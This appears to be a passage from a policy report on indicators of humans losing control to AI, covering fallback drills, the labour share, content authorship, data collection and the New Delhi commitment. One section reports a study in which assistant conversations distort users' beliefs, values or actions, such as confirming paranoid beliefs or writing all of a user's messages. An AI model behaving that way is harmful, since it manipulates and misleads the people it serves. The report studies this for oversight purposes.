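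A better national indicator would count the critical services that somebody abroad could switch off and record how long each could keep running afterward. Open-weight models would lower that number, but their developers cannot monitor or stop misuse once the models are downloaded, and users can train away the safeguards. The Panel considers this a gap that governments need to address as such models become more dangerous. It also suggests that coalitions of countries may have to pool data, money, computing power and talent, since few countries can develop leading AI alone.

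Losing bargaining power to another country is different from losing human control to AI. If a foreign government can shut down a country's hospitals, people are still in control. But the two problems interact. A government that fears losing access to foreign AI has a reason to build its own quickly, and one that already depends on a foreign model has little leverage to insist on changes to how the model works.

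### Drills and paper reports

Regulators can ask firms whether they could operate without AI, or require them to try. Surveys take little effort and cover every firm. Nearly all of the finance data comes from them, although the Financial Stability Board acknowledges that surveys alone may not be enough to judge how critical a service is.

In a withdrawal drill, inspectors might choose a random date and tell a payment operator to process a tenth of that day's payments without AI. They would record how many payments go through on time, how many contain errors, and how many staff the work takes. If 30 of the operator's 60 trained people spend the whole day on that tenth, the operator could process about a fifth of its payments without AI with all 60 working, even if it had planned for more.

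Drills can also reveal problems that a questionnaire would miss. For example, the manual procedure may need a customer file that only the AI system can open, or the few people who know the old software may have left. Replaying old cases is safer than running a drill on real payments, but it would miss the locked file, so the most convincing drills carry some risk for real customers. In a hospital or an air traffic control centre, that risk may be unacceptable, and drills would have to use replayed cases.

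Inspectors can test a random sample of operators instead of all of them. If 100 operators report a tested fallback, and inspectors drill 20 of them at random and find that 12 can keep running without AI, the true number is probably between 40 and 80. That range is wide, but all of it is well below the reported 100, and the other 80 operators would know that they might be tested later.

A drill at one operator cannot show what would happen if all of them lost their AI at once. Each of the eight customers in the example might name the same second supplier as its alternative and successfully test the switch. If that supplier had spare capacity for only two of them, the other six would have no backup in a shared outage, even though all eight had reported truthfully and passed their drills. Regulators therefore need to see every operator's answers and add up the planned demand on each supplier,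 but firms will usually insist that those answers stay confidential.

### How dependence does on the four tests

The main weakness of dependence as an indicator is that it does not reliably distinguish losing control from getting help. Taken alone, it would count most of the useful infrastructure of the last century as a loss of control. Nobody could run a modern telephone network by hand, for example, but few people feel that they have lost control of the telephone. High dependence is a warning sign when other evidence also points to lost control, such as reviewers catching few planted errors or officials no longer being able to predict what the system will do.

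This indicator is best at showing whether people could reverse a shift to AI, which the automation share and the override rate hardly measure. If two offices were equally automated, a drill would quickly show which could still go back to manual work.

Comparing countries would require an agreed minimum level of service. If one country counts payments as failed after a day's delay and another after a week's, the second will look more resilient even if their staff and software are identical. The Financial Stability Board stresses that how critical a service is varies between firms and over time, so a shared test would probably work better than a shared list of critical services. For example, countries could agree to report what share of its normal volume each type of service handled on the third day of a drill.

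Operators can easily game written reports by calling an untried plan a fallback or relabeling a bought model as their own. They could also game announced drills by bringing back retired staff for the day. If drills were held on random dates and at realistic volume, the easiest way to pass might be to keep enough people who can do the work.

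## Influence over the economy, culture and government

People could be losing influence over their country as a whole even if every office in it reviewed its software carefully and kept enough staff to work without the software. For example, workers might receive a shrinking share of firms' income, or machines might produce most of what people read. Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose metrics for whole systems.

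Proposed indicators for the economy include labour's share of GDP, AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI, the amount AI spends without supervision, and the distribution of wealth between AI-heavy industries and those that rely on people. Proposed cultural indicators include the proportion of widely consumed content created by AI rather than people, and how common and deep relationships between people and AI are. For politics, they include the complexity of legislation, AI's role in law, policy and security, and how well traditional democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes. Another proposal is to track how the economy, culture and politics affect one another, for example by measuring how far AI takes part in lobbying.

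They do not define these metrics in detail or give figures for most of them. Statistics offices already publish the labour share, but little else on the list. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) similarly concludes about its own variables that public sources can show the economy moving toward AI agents, but that measuring whether people still govern those agents needs new data from each sector, such as how often automated decisions are reversed.

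### What AI earns and spends

National accounts divide GDP mainly into pay, profits and taxes, so whatever AI earns for a firm counts as profit. Kulveit and colleagues want a category for AI separate from labour and capital, but it is hard to say what belongs in it.

Suppose an insurer pays its claims handlers $6 million a year and replaces them with software rented for $1 million a year. The software company's sales rise by $1 million, and the insurer's profit rises by $5 million. The income attributed to AI is $1 million if statisticians count what the software costs and $6 million if they count what the work used to cost. If the software company halves its price the next year, the first figure falls to $500,000 even though the software does the same work.

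Statisticians could build a separate account for AI, like those that add up tourism's share of hotels, airlines and restaurants. They would have to ask firms what their AI does and what people would charge for the same work. Answers to the second question could become less reliable as fewer people did that work. A boom in data-centre construction could also raise a figure based on the AI industry's size before the new data centres had replaced any workers.

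Unsupervised AI spending is the money that AI systems spend without a person approving each purchase. Banks record who paid whom, but usually not whether a person or a program chose to pay. Payment messages could include that information in one extra field, if banks agreed on what to put in it. If a shop owner gives an AI $10,000 a month for advertising and it buys 50,000 adverts, she has approved all of the spending or none of it, depending on whether approving a budget counts as approving the purchases made with it.

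Financial trading could also dominate the national total. A program that buys and sells $1 million of shares ten times in a day generates $20 million of transactions. A volatile month on the stock market could therefore change the total more than households letting AI do their shopping, so a useful figure would exclude trading or report it separately.

### What labour's share measures

The labour share is the part of GDP paid to workers, including wages, salaries and employers' contributions to pensions and insurance. The American figure near 60% that Kulveit and colleagues cite covers the whole economy. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' separate figure for non-farm businesses has been in the mid-50s in recent years, down from above 60% around 2000. Most of that fall came before ChatGPT. Economists have blamed factories moving abroad, weaker unions, cheaper machinery, and the growth of very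 profitable firms with small payrolls.

Other causes are temporary. In a recession, profits often fall faster than wages, so labour's share rises while workers are losing their jobs. When the oil price rises, labour's share falls in oil-exporting countries, because most of the extra income is profit.

Self-employment makes the labour share of GDP harder to measure because a self-employed plumber's income pays for both her work and her van and tools. Suppose that out of a GDP of 1,000, employees earn 540 and the self-employed earn 90. The labour share is 54% if none of the 90 counts as pay, 60% if two-thirds does, and 63% if all of it does. A shift from employment to self-employment can therefore change the measured share even when nobody's work has changed.

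AI could also lower labour's share of GDP through the cost of replacing its chips. Suppose workers earn 600 out of a GDP of 1,000, and replacing worn-out equipment costs 160. Labour gets 60% of GDP and about 71% of what remains after replacement. If short-lived chips push the replacement cost up to 200 and workers still get 71% of what remains, their share of GDP falls to 57%. Countries should publish the labour share both before and after replacement costs, since only the second shows how people divide the income they can spend.

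### The fall from 60% towards zero

The UN Panel cites a scenario from *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) in which output rises roughly tenfold and real wages fall sharply. Labour's share of income drops from around 60% towards zero once automation passes about 80% of tasks. The paper presents this as a model rather than a forecast.

In the model, all work consists of small tasks that differ in how much computing power a machine needs to do them. Machines or people can do the tasks that need less, and only people can do the rest. The tasks complement one another, so a firm cannot make up for missing legal advice by producing more spreadsheets. As machines take over more tasks, the remaining human-only tasks limit total output, and wages rise. Eventually so few human-only tasks are left that people are no longer scarce. Some people then have to compete directly with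 machines, and everyone's wage falls to what a firm would pay for a machine to do the same work.

That point comes when machines can do a fraction K / (K + L) of tasks, where K is the amount of capital (machines) and L the amount of labour, in units that do equal work. Korinek and Suh give an example with ten units of capital for every unit of labour and tasks that are very hard to substitute for one another. Their equations give labour's share of income as 1 / (1 + (a / (1 − a))⁵ / 10,000), where a is the fraction of tasks that machines can do, until a reaches 10/11, or about 91%.

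| Tasks machines can do | Output (no automation = 1) | Wage (no automation = 1) | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | over 99% |
| 80% | 7.3 | 6.6 | 91% |
| 85% | 9.5 | 6.0 | 63% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.6 | 14% |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

The Panel's figures of tenfold output and 80% seem to come from this example. But labour's share does not start near 60% in the example, and it ends at 9% rather than zero because the amount of capital is fixed. Korinek and Suh also simulate economies that keep adding capital, starting from a labour share of 66%. In their baseline scenario, machines can do every task within 20 years. Wages grow slightly, then collapse before automation is complete. Output keeps growing by 18% a year while wages stay flat, so labour's share falls towards zero. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) summarises the same simulation.

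The 80% threshold depends on the amounts of capital and labour. With equal amounts, people stop being scarce once machines can do 50% of tasks. With the simulations' starting amounts, the figure is 82%. If some tasks always remain for people, whether labour's share of income collapses depends on how fast the human-only tasks disappear. With the paper's simulation values, labour's share goes to zero if these tasks shrink by more than 18% a year. If they shrink by between 9% and 18% a year, wages grow and labour's share rises towards 100%, because people do the few tasks that limit everything else. At slower rates, wages grow and labour's share stays steady.

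A society can also reserve some jobs for people, such as judge and priest. Korinek and Suh find that enough of these jobs can keep wages growing even when machines could do every task.

### A late signal

In this model, the labour share is a late signal of automation. It is still 91% when machines can do four-fifths of all tasks, then falls by more than three-quarters while automation advances by ten percentage points. As with wages, a country that tracked only the labour share would see nothing wrong until shortly before the drop. The example is the pessimistic limit because it holds capital fixed, whereas firms would be buying more machines in the meantime, which supports wages in the model.

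The labour share is worth tracking because it could give early warning that citizens are losing political influence. Kulveit and colleagues argue that rulers heed citizens partly because they need their work and taxes. If so, pay would fall before elections stopped mattering. But the share does not follow a smooth curve in real economies, and in America it has already lost several points for reasons unrelated to AI. A fall of three points would therefore prove little, and by the time the share had clearly fallen, say by thirty points, workers would have much less bargaining power to respond.

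The total also doesn't show how pay is distributed among workers. In one version of the model, a shrinking group of highly skilled workers earns ever higher wages while most workers' labour loses value, so labour's share could hold steady for a while. The share going to workers outside the top tenth would probably be a better measure of how many people still have bargaining power.

### Young Americans and Danish workers

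Hiring may change sooner than pay, since a firm can stop recruiting beginners before it dismisses anyone. The UN Panel reports that employment has declined in relative terms among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. But Danish studies have found near-zero effects on hours, wages or hiring across the whole economy.

Both findings could be right even if AI had the same effect in both countries. If young people in exposed jobs make up 2% of a workforce and a fifth of them lose their jobs, total employment falls by 0.4%, which a study of the whole economy could easily miss.

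The difference between Denmark and the United States could also be real. The Panel says the evidence depends on institutions, and Danish employers and unions negotiate many workplace changes. American technology firms also hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back as interest rates rose, which hurt young programmers whether or not AI could do their work. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to run the same analysis on both countries' payroll records, using the same age groups and list of exposed occupations.

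Counting layoffs that employers attribute to AI would be easier but less reliable, because some firms exaggerate their use of AI, a problem the Panel warns of in the current wave of layoffs. The number of new jobs also offers limited reassurance. The Panel notes that about 60% of American employment in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940, but Korinek and Suh argue that new jobs usually recombine old tasks. A prompt engineer, who writes instructions for AI, has to define a goal, read the output and judge it, all of which people did before. If machines can do each of those tasks, they can do the new job too.

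### Who makes what people read and watch

Platforms know how many people view an article or a video, but often not whether AI made it. Researchers can run detection software on samples, but even a fairly accurate detector can overstate AI's share when AI content is rare. If 5% of articles come from AI, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of human articles, it will flag more than 9% of all articles. As AI writing improves and detectors miss more of it, the measured share could fall while the true share rises.

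Kulveit and colleagues are right to specify "widely consumed" content. If a million AI-written articles get ten readers each and a thousand human-written ones get 90,000 each, AI wrote 99.9% of the articles but only 10% of what people read. A national figure would need viewing data from platforms, a record of how each popular item was made, and an agreed category for AI drafts edited by journalists. The figure could also change because audiences move from television to short videos, even if AI's share of each medium stays the same.

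Authorship is a weak measure of influence, since a human writer may take her opinions from a chatbot. Kulveit and colleagues also want tests of how well AI can persuade people, and researchers have started to run them. The UN Panel reports that extra training after a language model's basic training increased its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and prompting added another 27%. False claims persuaded people as well as true ones. These experiments show how AI could affect public opinion, but not how much it already has.

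### One and a half million conversations

The best data on how AI influences individuals come from *Who's in Charge?*, an analysis by Sharma and colleagues of about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. ICML, a machine-learning conference, lists the paper in its 2026 programme.

Under one definition, a person is disempowered in a particular situation if her beliefs about it are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically hers, or her actions go against her values. For example, an AI could disempower someone deciding whether to support a project that would clear a forest by convincing her that the forest is scrubland, pressuring her into putting economic needs above wildlife, or drafting a public comment for her that misstates her position. Losing a skill does not count by itself, so someone who has forgotten how to navigate by the stars but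 has GPS is not disempowered.

A conversation seldom reveals what a person really values, so the researchers mostly measured its potential to lead to such distortions. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated that potential in the rest, from none to severe. Software grouped similar conversations and summarised each group, so no researcher read an individual's messages. Anthropic reports the rates in its summary of the study.

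| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Distortion of actions has the highest rate of moderate cases and the lowest rate of severe cases, so publishing only one level could make it look like the biggest problem or the smallest. In a severe case, the AI might confirm a user's belief that her family is conspiring against her, or write every message she sends to a partner. The researchers estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day that involve severe distortion of reality.

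About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential to disempower the user, compared with about 5% on health and under 1% on software. About 1 in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example in an acute crisis, and these conversations had a higher potential to disempower.

About 1 conversation in 2,100 showed signs that the user had adopted a false belief or acted on it, and about 1 in 5,600 showed signs that the user had done something against their own values, such as sending a message Claude wrote and later regretting it. These rates are probably underestimates, because people who regret something have little reason to return and tell Claude.

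Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited time, so the researchers studied the trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the period, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. A shift towards personal topics doesn't explain the rise, because the rates also rose within those topics. New Claude models came out at about the same time, but users may also have become more willing to discuss their troubles, or the people who leave ratings may have changed. If better models make fewer simple mistakes, fewer users will complain about them, and disempowering conversations will make up more of the rated sample even if they are no more common.

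Users gave high ratings to potentially disempowering conversations, but below-average ratings when there were signs that they had acted against their values. Users who had adopted false beliefs remained satisfied.

The study has serious limits. It covers one company's assistant and looks at each conversation separately, so it cannot follow a user who gradually hands over more of her life. Its ratings are also approximate. On a test set, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a person's, but the scale has only four levels. If the model rated one in twenty moderate distortions of reality as severe, those errors would make up about a quarter of the cases it rated severe.

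The paper also distinguishes what it measures from gradual disempowerment, which is more permanent and affects whole institutions. It suggests the two are connected, because if teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone, and the AI distorts what those teams express, important work could drift away from human values before AI replaces anyone.

Other companies could repeat the study, because the researchers published their prompts and rating scales. A yearly series would need to keep the same rating model, or have the old and new models rate the same conversations. Otherwise, a new model's stricter ratings could be mistaken for a change in users. Someone outside the company would also need to check a sample. The UN Panel wants AI developers to give national statistical systems more access for measurement, in ways that protect privacy.

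### Laws nobody can read

Legislation is the easiest item on the political list to measure, since many governments publish their laws online. Software can measure a law's word count, sentence length and number of cross-references. But many countries' laws were growing before AI existed, and merging two statutes can suddenly shorten them. AI could also make long laws easier to follow by explaining them.

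Length can also mislead when a law is short. If a tax law said only "Each taxpayer owes the amount that the model calculates," nobody could work out their tax from it. A better indicator would be how well people understand new laws. Each year, a sample of officials and citizens could answer questions about them without using AI, such as whether a described family qualifies for a benefit. The test would be cheap, but nobody has a baseline from before lawmakers used AI.

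Registers of government algorithms give only a partial view of AI's role in policy, because they cover the tools agencies declare and not how a minister formed her opinion. Rulings and parliamentary records name the judge or speaker even if AI drafted the text. Sharma and colleagues mention that some members of Britain's House of Commons appear to use AI to write speeches. Parliaments and courts could ask for disclosure of AI drafting, but members who feared criticism would underreport it, and a new disclosure rule could raise reported use even if actual use stayed the same.

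Whether democratic mechanisms still work is the most important question on the list and the hardest to quantify. Researchers could record what parties promised before an election and how much of it the winner carried out, but a recession, a coalition partner or a court can also stop a government from keeping its promises. In the invented tax office, the minister's order on leniency would count as a promise kept, because her only evidence came from the software responsible for carrying it out. Someone independent would have to check a sample of taxpayers to confirm that the order was followed.

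### One dashboard or one number

*Tracking AI Influence* is a website that collects metrics on AI's influence over the economy, culture and society and shows them alongside news about gradual disempowerment. A site like this makes it easy to find out which figures already exist. But it can only collect what others publish, and nobody yet publishes most of what Kulveit and colleagues ask for. The site's stated aim is to show how much influence AI has, which is different from how much influence people have lost. News coverage is a poor substitute for missing data, because the number of stories depends on how interested journalists are.

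A government might prefer a single index because it is easier to explain than twelve indicators, but an average can hide a severe loss in one system. Suppose each country gets three scores from 0 to 1, for people's influence over its economy, culture and government. Country A scores 0.7 on all three. Country B scores 1, 1 and 0.1, because AI in effect runs its government. Both average 0.7. The United Nations' Human Development Index multiplies its three scores and takes the cube root, which would give A 0.7 and B 0.46. If a loss in one system spreads to the others, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, the lowest score, 0.1 for B, may be the best warning.

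These are different judgments about what matters, and data cannot settle them. Sienicki and Sienicki use a scale from 0 to 1 for human agency only as conceptual shorthand. They note that the scale does not specify how influence is distributed among people or which decisions people can still contest, and that any assessment involves judgments about whose interests count.

An index also needs a score for every component, so its compilers would have to guess the missing ones or leave them out. If they left them out, the index would mostly follow the labour share and the length of the law, both of which can change for years for reasons unrelated to AI. Governments would do better to publish each figure separately, mark which ones are missing, and spend the money for an index on collecting those.

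## Who would collect the data, and how it is made comparable

Nobody yet collects most of the data that could reveal a loss of control. National statistical offices, sector regulators, AI developers and independent researchers could each collect part of it. They differ in what they can observe, what they can require others to disclose, and what they stand to gain from the results.

### Four collectors

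National statistical offices already survey thousands of firms and households on a fixed schedule, and in many countries the law obliges firms to answer. The law usually forbids the office from passing a firm's answers to the tax authority or a regulator, so firms have less reason to lie. Statisticians value long, consistent data series, which are useful for tracking a slow loss of control. But a survey collects only what respondents know. A manager may be unaware that half her staff draft their reports with a chatbot, and nobody can tell an interviewer how many of an AI's errors went unnoticed. Statistical offices also depend on governments for their budgets and their leaders' jobs. In August 2025, President Trump dismissed the head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics on the day of a weak employment report, claiming without evidence that she had rigged the figures.

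Sector regulators can demand logs, send inspectors and order a drill. Financial supervisors, for example, already collect registers of technology suppliers. But each regulator sees one sector and defines its terms for its own purposes, so a bank supervisor's "critical service" may not match a hospital inspector's. Regulators also have a reason not to publish a bad result, because people may ask why the regulator allowed it. Government offices such as the invented tax office often have no sector regulator. The closest substitute is a national audit office like GAO, which reports to the legislature rather than to the ministers it examines.

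AI developers can see use as it happens, in more detail than any survey could capture. They can see what people ask for, when, and how often they interrupt the AI. But they see little of what users do with the answers and nothing of what happens on rival products. Few laws require them to publish usage data, and they benefit from figures that make their products look popular and harmless.

Independent researchers have no legal powers, but they can check what others publish. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (2026) linked entries for the same systems across three years of the American inventory. Of 272 uses that agencies had classified as affecting rights or safety in 2024, 44 fell outside the new "high-impact" category in 2025, which freed the agencies from reporting impact assessments, monitoring and appeals for them. Most of these entries gave no reason or only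 a template sentence. Brookings traced a somewhat different set of uses and also found that about one in six had lost the label, so the result does not seem to depend on one team's method of matching records. Relying on researchers is a weak long-term arrangement, however, because journals and funders reward new findings, and few funders will pay someone to repeat the same measurement for ten years.

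No single collector could supply all the figures that earlier proposals call for.

| Figure | Best-placed collector | What the collector would need |
|---|---|---|
| Share of firms that use AI, and for what | Statistical office | A few questions in an existing survey |
| Share of cases decided without a person | Regulator or audit office | Case logs with agreed fields |
| Share of planted errors that reviewers catch | Regulator or audit office | Power to insert fictional cases |
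| Work an office can do without AI | Regulator or audit office | Power to order drills |
| How people use AI assistants | Developer | An outsider to check the method |
| Whether the published figures agree | Independent researchers | Access to the underlying records |

### From a definition to a published figure

Harmonising an indicator takes five steps: a common definition, a model questionnaire, a pilot, national adoption and publication. Thirty countries might follow these steps, for example, to ask firms how long they could keep operating without AI.

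Their statisticians first need a common definition of AI. The OECD's member countries agreed on one in 2019 and revised it in 2023, and the EU's AI Act uses a very similar one. But a legal definition can be too broad for a survey. This one covers email spam filters, so nearly every firm with an email account would count as an AI user. They would also have to decide how much of its normal work a firm must manage to count as operating.

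They then write a model questionnaire, which fixes the exact wording, the possible answers, the period the questions cover and the kinds of firms to survey. The answers might be "less than a day", "less than a week", "less than a month", "a month or longer" and "don't know". Fixed answers let countries add up the replies, which they couldn't do if firms answered in their own words.

In the pilot, a small group of firms answers the questions and explains what they took each one to mean, a process statisticians call cognitive testing. According to the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* filing, OMB approved extra questions about AI in May 2025 on condition that the Bureau first finish its cognitive testing. A pilot of the withdrawal question might show that shopkeepers thought only of chatbots and forgot the software that checks their card payments for fraud.

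Harmonised questions diverge most easily when national offices adopt them. Each office has to translate the questionnaire and fit it into its own survey, and one may drop an answer option to save space or survey only firms with more than 50 employees. EU law requires member states to supply agreed statistics on firms' use of technology, whereas OECD members can change or ignore the OECD's model survey on the same subject.

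Each country publishes its results with the response rate, the exact question and any departures from the model. Without this information, a user cannot tell whether a difference between two countries is real or comes from their methods.

Governments mostly skipped these steps when they built their registers of public-sector AI. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026) finds that the registers differ in who has to report, which fields the form includes, what officials fill in and what is made public. It concludes that registers do not directly reflect how governments use AI. If one country lists each model separately and another lists each programme, the first will look more automated even if both run the same software.

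### Three surveys with nearly the same answer

The best-established international data on AI cover whether firms use it. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 20% of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. National figures ranged from about 5% in Romania to 42% in Denmark. The OECD, which compiles its members' surveys, also put the share at about 20% for 2025. In the United States, between 17% and 20% of firms used AI from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

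The three results are less alike than they look. The Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2025) explains that the American survey, which runs every two weeks, represents all businesses with employees except farms. This includes a café with one waiter, which Eurostat leaves out. Eurostat also shows firms a list of technologies, such as speech recognition and text generation, and counts any firm that uses at least one. An owner who would answer "no" to a general question about AI might recognise something on the list.

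The share of firms using AI depends heavily on which firms are counted, because large firms use AI more. The Census Bureau found that 37% of American firms with at least 250 employees used it. Suppose that three-quarters of a country's firms have fewer than ten employees, and that 16% of those use AI, compared with 26% of larger firms. The share is 18.5% for all firms and 26% without the smallest. An American figure that left out firms with fewer than ten employees, as Eurostat's does, would probably be above 20%.

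A single survey can give very different adoption rates depending on how firms are counted. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that 18% of American firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares this survey with a survey of individuals, about 41% of whom used generative AI for work in November 2025. Part of that gap may come from employees who use AI without their employer's knowledge, and part from differences between the samples. For a question about human influence, the employee-weighted figure is more useful than the plain count, because a bank with 50,000 staff affects more people than a café.

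The American survey also asks firms about their plans. At the beginning of 2025, around 9% planned to use AI within six months, and the Federal Reserve (2026) notes that actual use by the end of June was in line with that. Over 20% expected to use it in the first half of 2026, but the Census Bureau's figures for actual use were still between 17% and 20% in early May. Firms' plans may therefore be a useful but inexact early signal of adoption.

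### What a change of wording does to a trend

Until autumn 2025, the US Census Bureau asked businesses whether they used AI "in producing goods or services". EIG, an American research group, reports that the share of firms using AI by that definition rose from 4.6% at the beginning of 2024 to 10% in September 2025. A plumber who used AI to write her adverts, sort her tax records or suggest new services could truthfully answer "no". In November the Bureau began asking about use in any business function, and the share was 17.3%.

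Someone who plotted the figures without reading the notes would think AI use had risen by 73% in two months. By Allen's figures, AI use as measured by the old question had taken a year to grow by 68%.

The new question is better, but the change makes it hard to say how fast AI use has grown since early 2024. If the old question would still have produced 10% in November, a statistician could adjust the earlier figures by multiplying them by 1.73, the ratio between the two results, or by adding 7.3 percentage points, the difference.

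| Treatment of the old figures | Early 2024 | November 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 4.6% | 17.3% | 3.8 times |
| Multiply by 1.73 | 8.0% | 17.3% | 2.2 times |
| Add 7.3 points | 11.9% | 17.3% | 1.5 times |

Adding is right if firms that used AI only for side tasks were already doing so in early 2024, and multiplying is right if that group grew as fast as the others. Neither assumption can be checked directly, because nobody can go back and survey the firms at that time.

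A statistical office can reduce the problem by asking half of its sample the old question and the other half the new one for a few rounds. With 10,000 firms in each half, the margin of error on each answer would be less than one percentage point. The office could then estimate the gap between the two questions' results at the time of the change, but not the gap two years earlier.

An indicator of control could show much larger jumps, because a change in what counts as a human decision can move an office's measured automation share from near 0% to near 100%. A government that loosened its definition could erase years of growing automation from the data.

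Neither version of the Census question covers control. A bakery that uses AI to write its adverts and a lender that lets AI refuse loans without review would both answer "yes". The Census Bureau asked more detailed extra questions over the winter of 2025–26. Its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026), which announced the results in May, says they show how adoption differs across businesses, and the working paper breaks AI use down by business function and by workers' tasks. This helps to show where a firm uses AI, but not whether a person or the AI makes the decisions.

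Two more questions would come closer to measuring human control. One could ask how often a person checks the AI's results before they take effect: always, for a sample, only when something looks wrong, or never. The other could be the question about operating without AI. Regulators would still need to check some of the answers by inspection.

### What developers' logs can and cannot show

Developers can analyse millions of conversations without anyone reading them by having software group and summarise them, as Sharma and colleagues did. The method Anthropic published for this in 2024 discards any group with too few people, because a description of three users might identify them.

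The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI sees such anonymised, aggregated data as one way to track AI after its release, but finds that developers have no common standard for producing it. Without one, two companies with identical users could publish very different results. Suppose 90 people each have one conversation in which they work on a task with an AI, and 10 people each have 30 conversations in which they hand the task over. A company that counts conversations would report that people hand over the task in 77% of them, while one that counts users would report that 10% do so.

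The minimum group size needs a standard too. If a company analyses one conversation from each of a million users and discards groups of fewer than 1,000, a country with 500 of those users would disappear from the results. A country with 20,000 of them, spread evenly over 50 topics, would have a national total but no figure for any topic. Small and poor countries would lose the most detail. A company could partly solve this by sampling more heavily in countries with few users.

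Even total use is hard to establish. The Panel notes that OpenAI reports nearly a billion weekly users for ChatGPT and that other large providers report hundreds of millions, but no provider publishes a figure that can be compared across platforms. Adding up the companies' totals would double-count anyone who uses two chatbots.

The largest gap in developers' data is the use of open-weight models that people run on their own computers, which developers cannot observe. A bank might screen loan applications with a model on the developer's servers, then switch to a downloaded model and stop reviewing the results. The developer's logs would show the bank's use falling to zero just as its staff gave up control. Counting downloads would not help much, since one download can serve a student's experiment or a million loan applications. Some business customers also have contracts under which the developer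 keeps no record of what they send. Developers' data therefore cannot replace surveys and inspections, through which statistical offices and regulators can question these users directly.

### The New Delhi commitment

At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, a group of AI companies promised to publish anonymised, aggregated findings on how people use their systems. The commitment is voluntary (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026) names eleven signatories, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. All eleven are American, Canadian or Indian, although Chinese companies make many of the most widely used open-weight models.

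The companies promised to publish by the next summit, which Partnership on AI's *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva* confirms will take place in Geneva in 2027. Anthropic's Economic Index already does roughly what the promise requires, so the promise may change little for some signatories.

Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* reports that the commitment is meant to produce evidence on jobs, skills, productivity and economic transformation. A company could keep it in full without measuring loss of control, for example by publishing which professions use its chatbot most. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told Nolan that delegates had discussed loss of control in the corridors but that it never reached the official outcome. The computer scientist Stuart Russell was more positive.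 He thought any commitments at all were a good sign and hoped they would lead to binding agreements.

The Asia Group says the companies should report their progress through channels such as the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 countries began in 2023. The OECD runs this framework, in which companies voluntarily fill in a questionnaire about how they manage AI risks. In the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, respondents choose from fixed answers and name the tools and metrics they use. Fixed answers are easier to compare than essays. But naming a metric does not disclose its value, so the questionnaire could show which companies track how users oversee their AI agents, but not whether that oversight is declining.

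The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wants countries to update their national statistical systems and developers to give those systems more access, rather than relying on voluntary reports alone. The Panel does not specify how the access would work, but there are precedents. Several European statistical offices calculate part of their inflation figures from supermarkets' till records, which show every price but not who bought what.

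A statistical office could write its own definitions and have each AI developer run them on its own logs, under an auditor's supervision, and return only the totals. Every developer would then measure the same things in the same way, and the office would never receive any private conversations. It would still have to trust that each developer had included all of its logs. If a developer could not satisfy an auditor that it had, the office should publish that developer's figure with a warning or leave it out.

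### Firms that keep secrets and states that do not report

Firms have commercial reasons for secrecy. A lender that revealed how many loans its AI decides would tell its competitors something about its costs. Statistical confidentiality answers part of this worry, but it also leaves gaps in the published data, because most offices refuse to publish a total that would let readers work out one firm's data. In the invented country with ten payment operators, one operator handled 55% of payments, so the office might have to withhold the figure for the whole sector. Figures would often be missing for markets with a few dominant firms, where the failure of one AI supplier would do the most harm. Offices could instead publish broad bands, such as "between 50% and 75%", or wait two years before releasing exact numbers.

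Selective reporting is harder to fix. Suppose a government invites 100 offices to publish the share of planted errors their reviewers catch, and the 50 that do so average 85%. The average for all 100 could be anywhere from 42.5% to 92.5%, and the offices that did not publish probably include many of the worst. If publication is voluntary, the published average may rise while oversight gets worse, because offices drop out as their results decline.

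Some countries will not report, or will leave out large areas. At the New Delhi summit, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, rejected centralised oversight of AI. The United States could still share statistics, as it has long done through the OECD, but his position makes a new reporting requirement unlikely in the near term. Almost no country will report military use, and the resolution that set up the UN Panel limits the Panel's work to the non-military domain.

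Poorer countries may want to report but lack the means. The Panel finds that the evidence on AI's economic effects comes mainly from rich countries, large firms and formal work, and warns that policies built on it may not suit the places where two-thirds of the world's workers live. Copying the American survey would not close that gap, because it leaves out farms and businesses without employees, which provide much of the work in many poor countries. Online surveys would miss the roughly one-quarter of the world's people who are offline. Adding short questions to these countries' existing household surveys would probably reach more people than a new survey of firms. Surveyors could ask, for instance, whether someone had applied for a loan or a benefit in the past year and, if so, had been able to reach a person about the decision.

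### How a ranking went wrong

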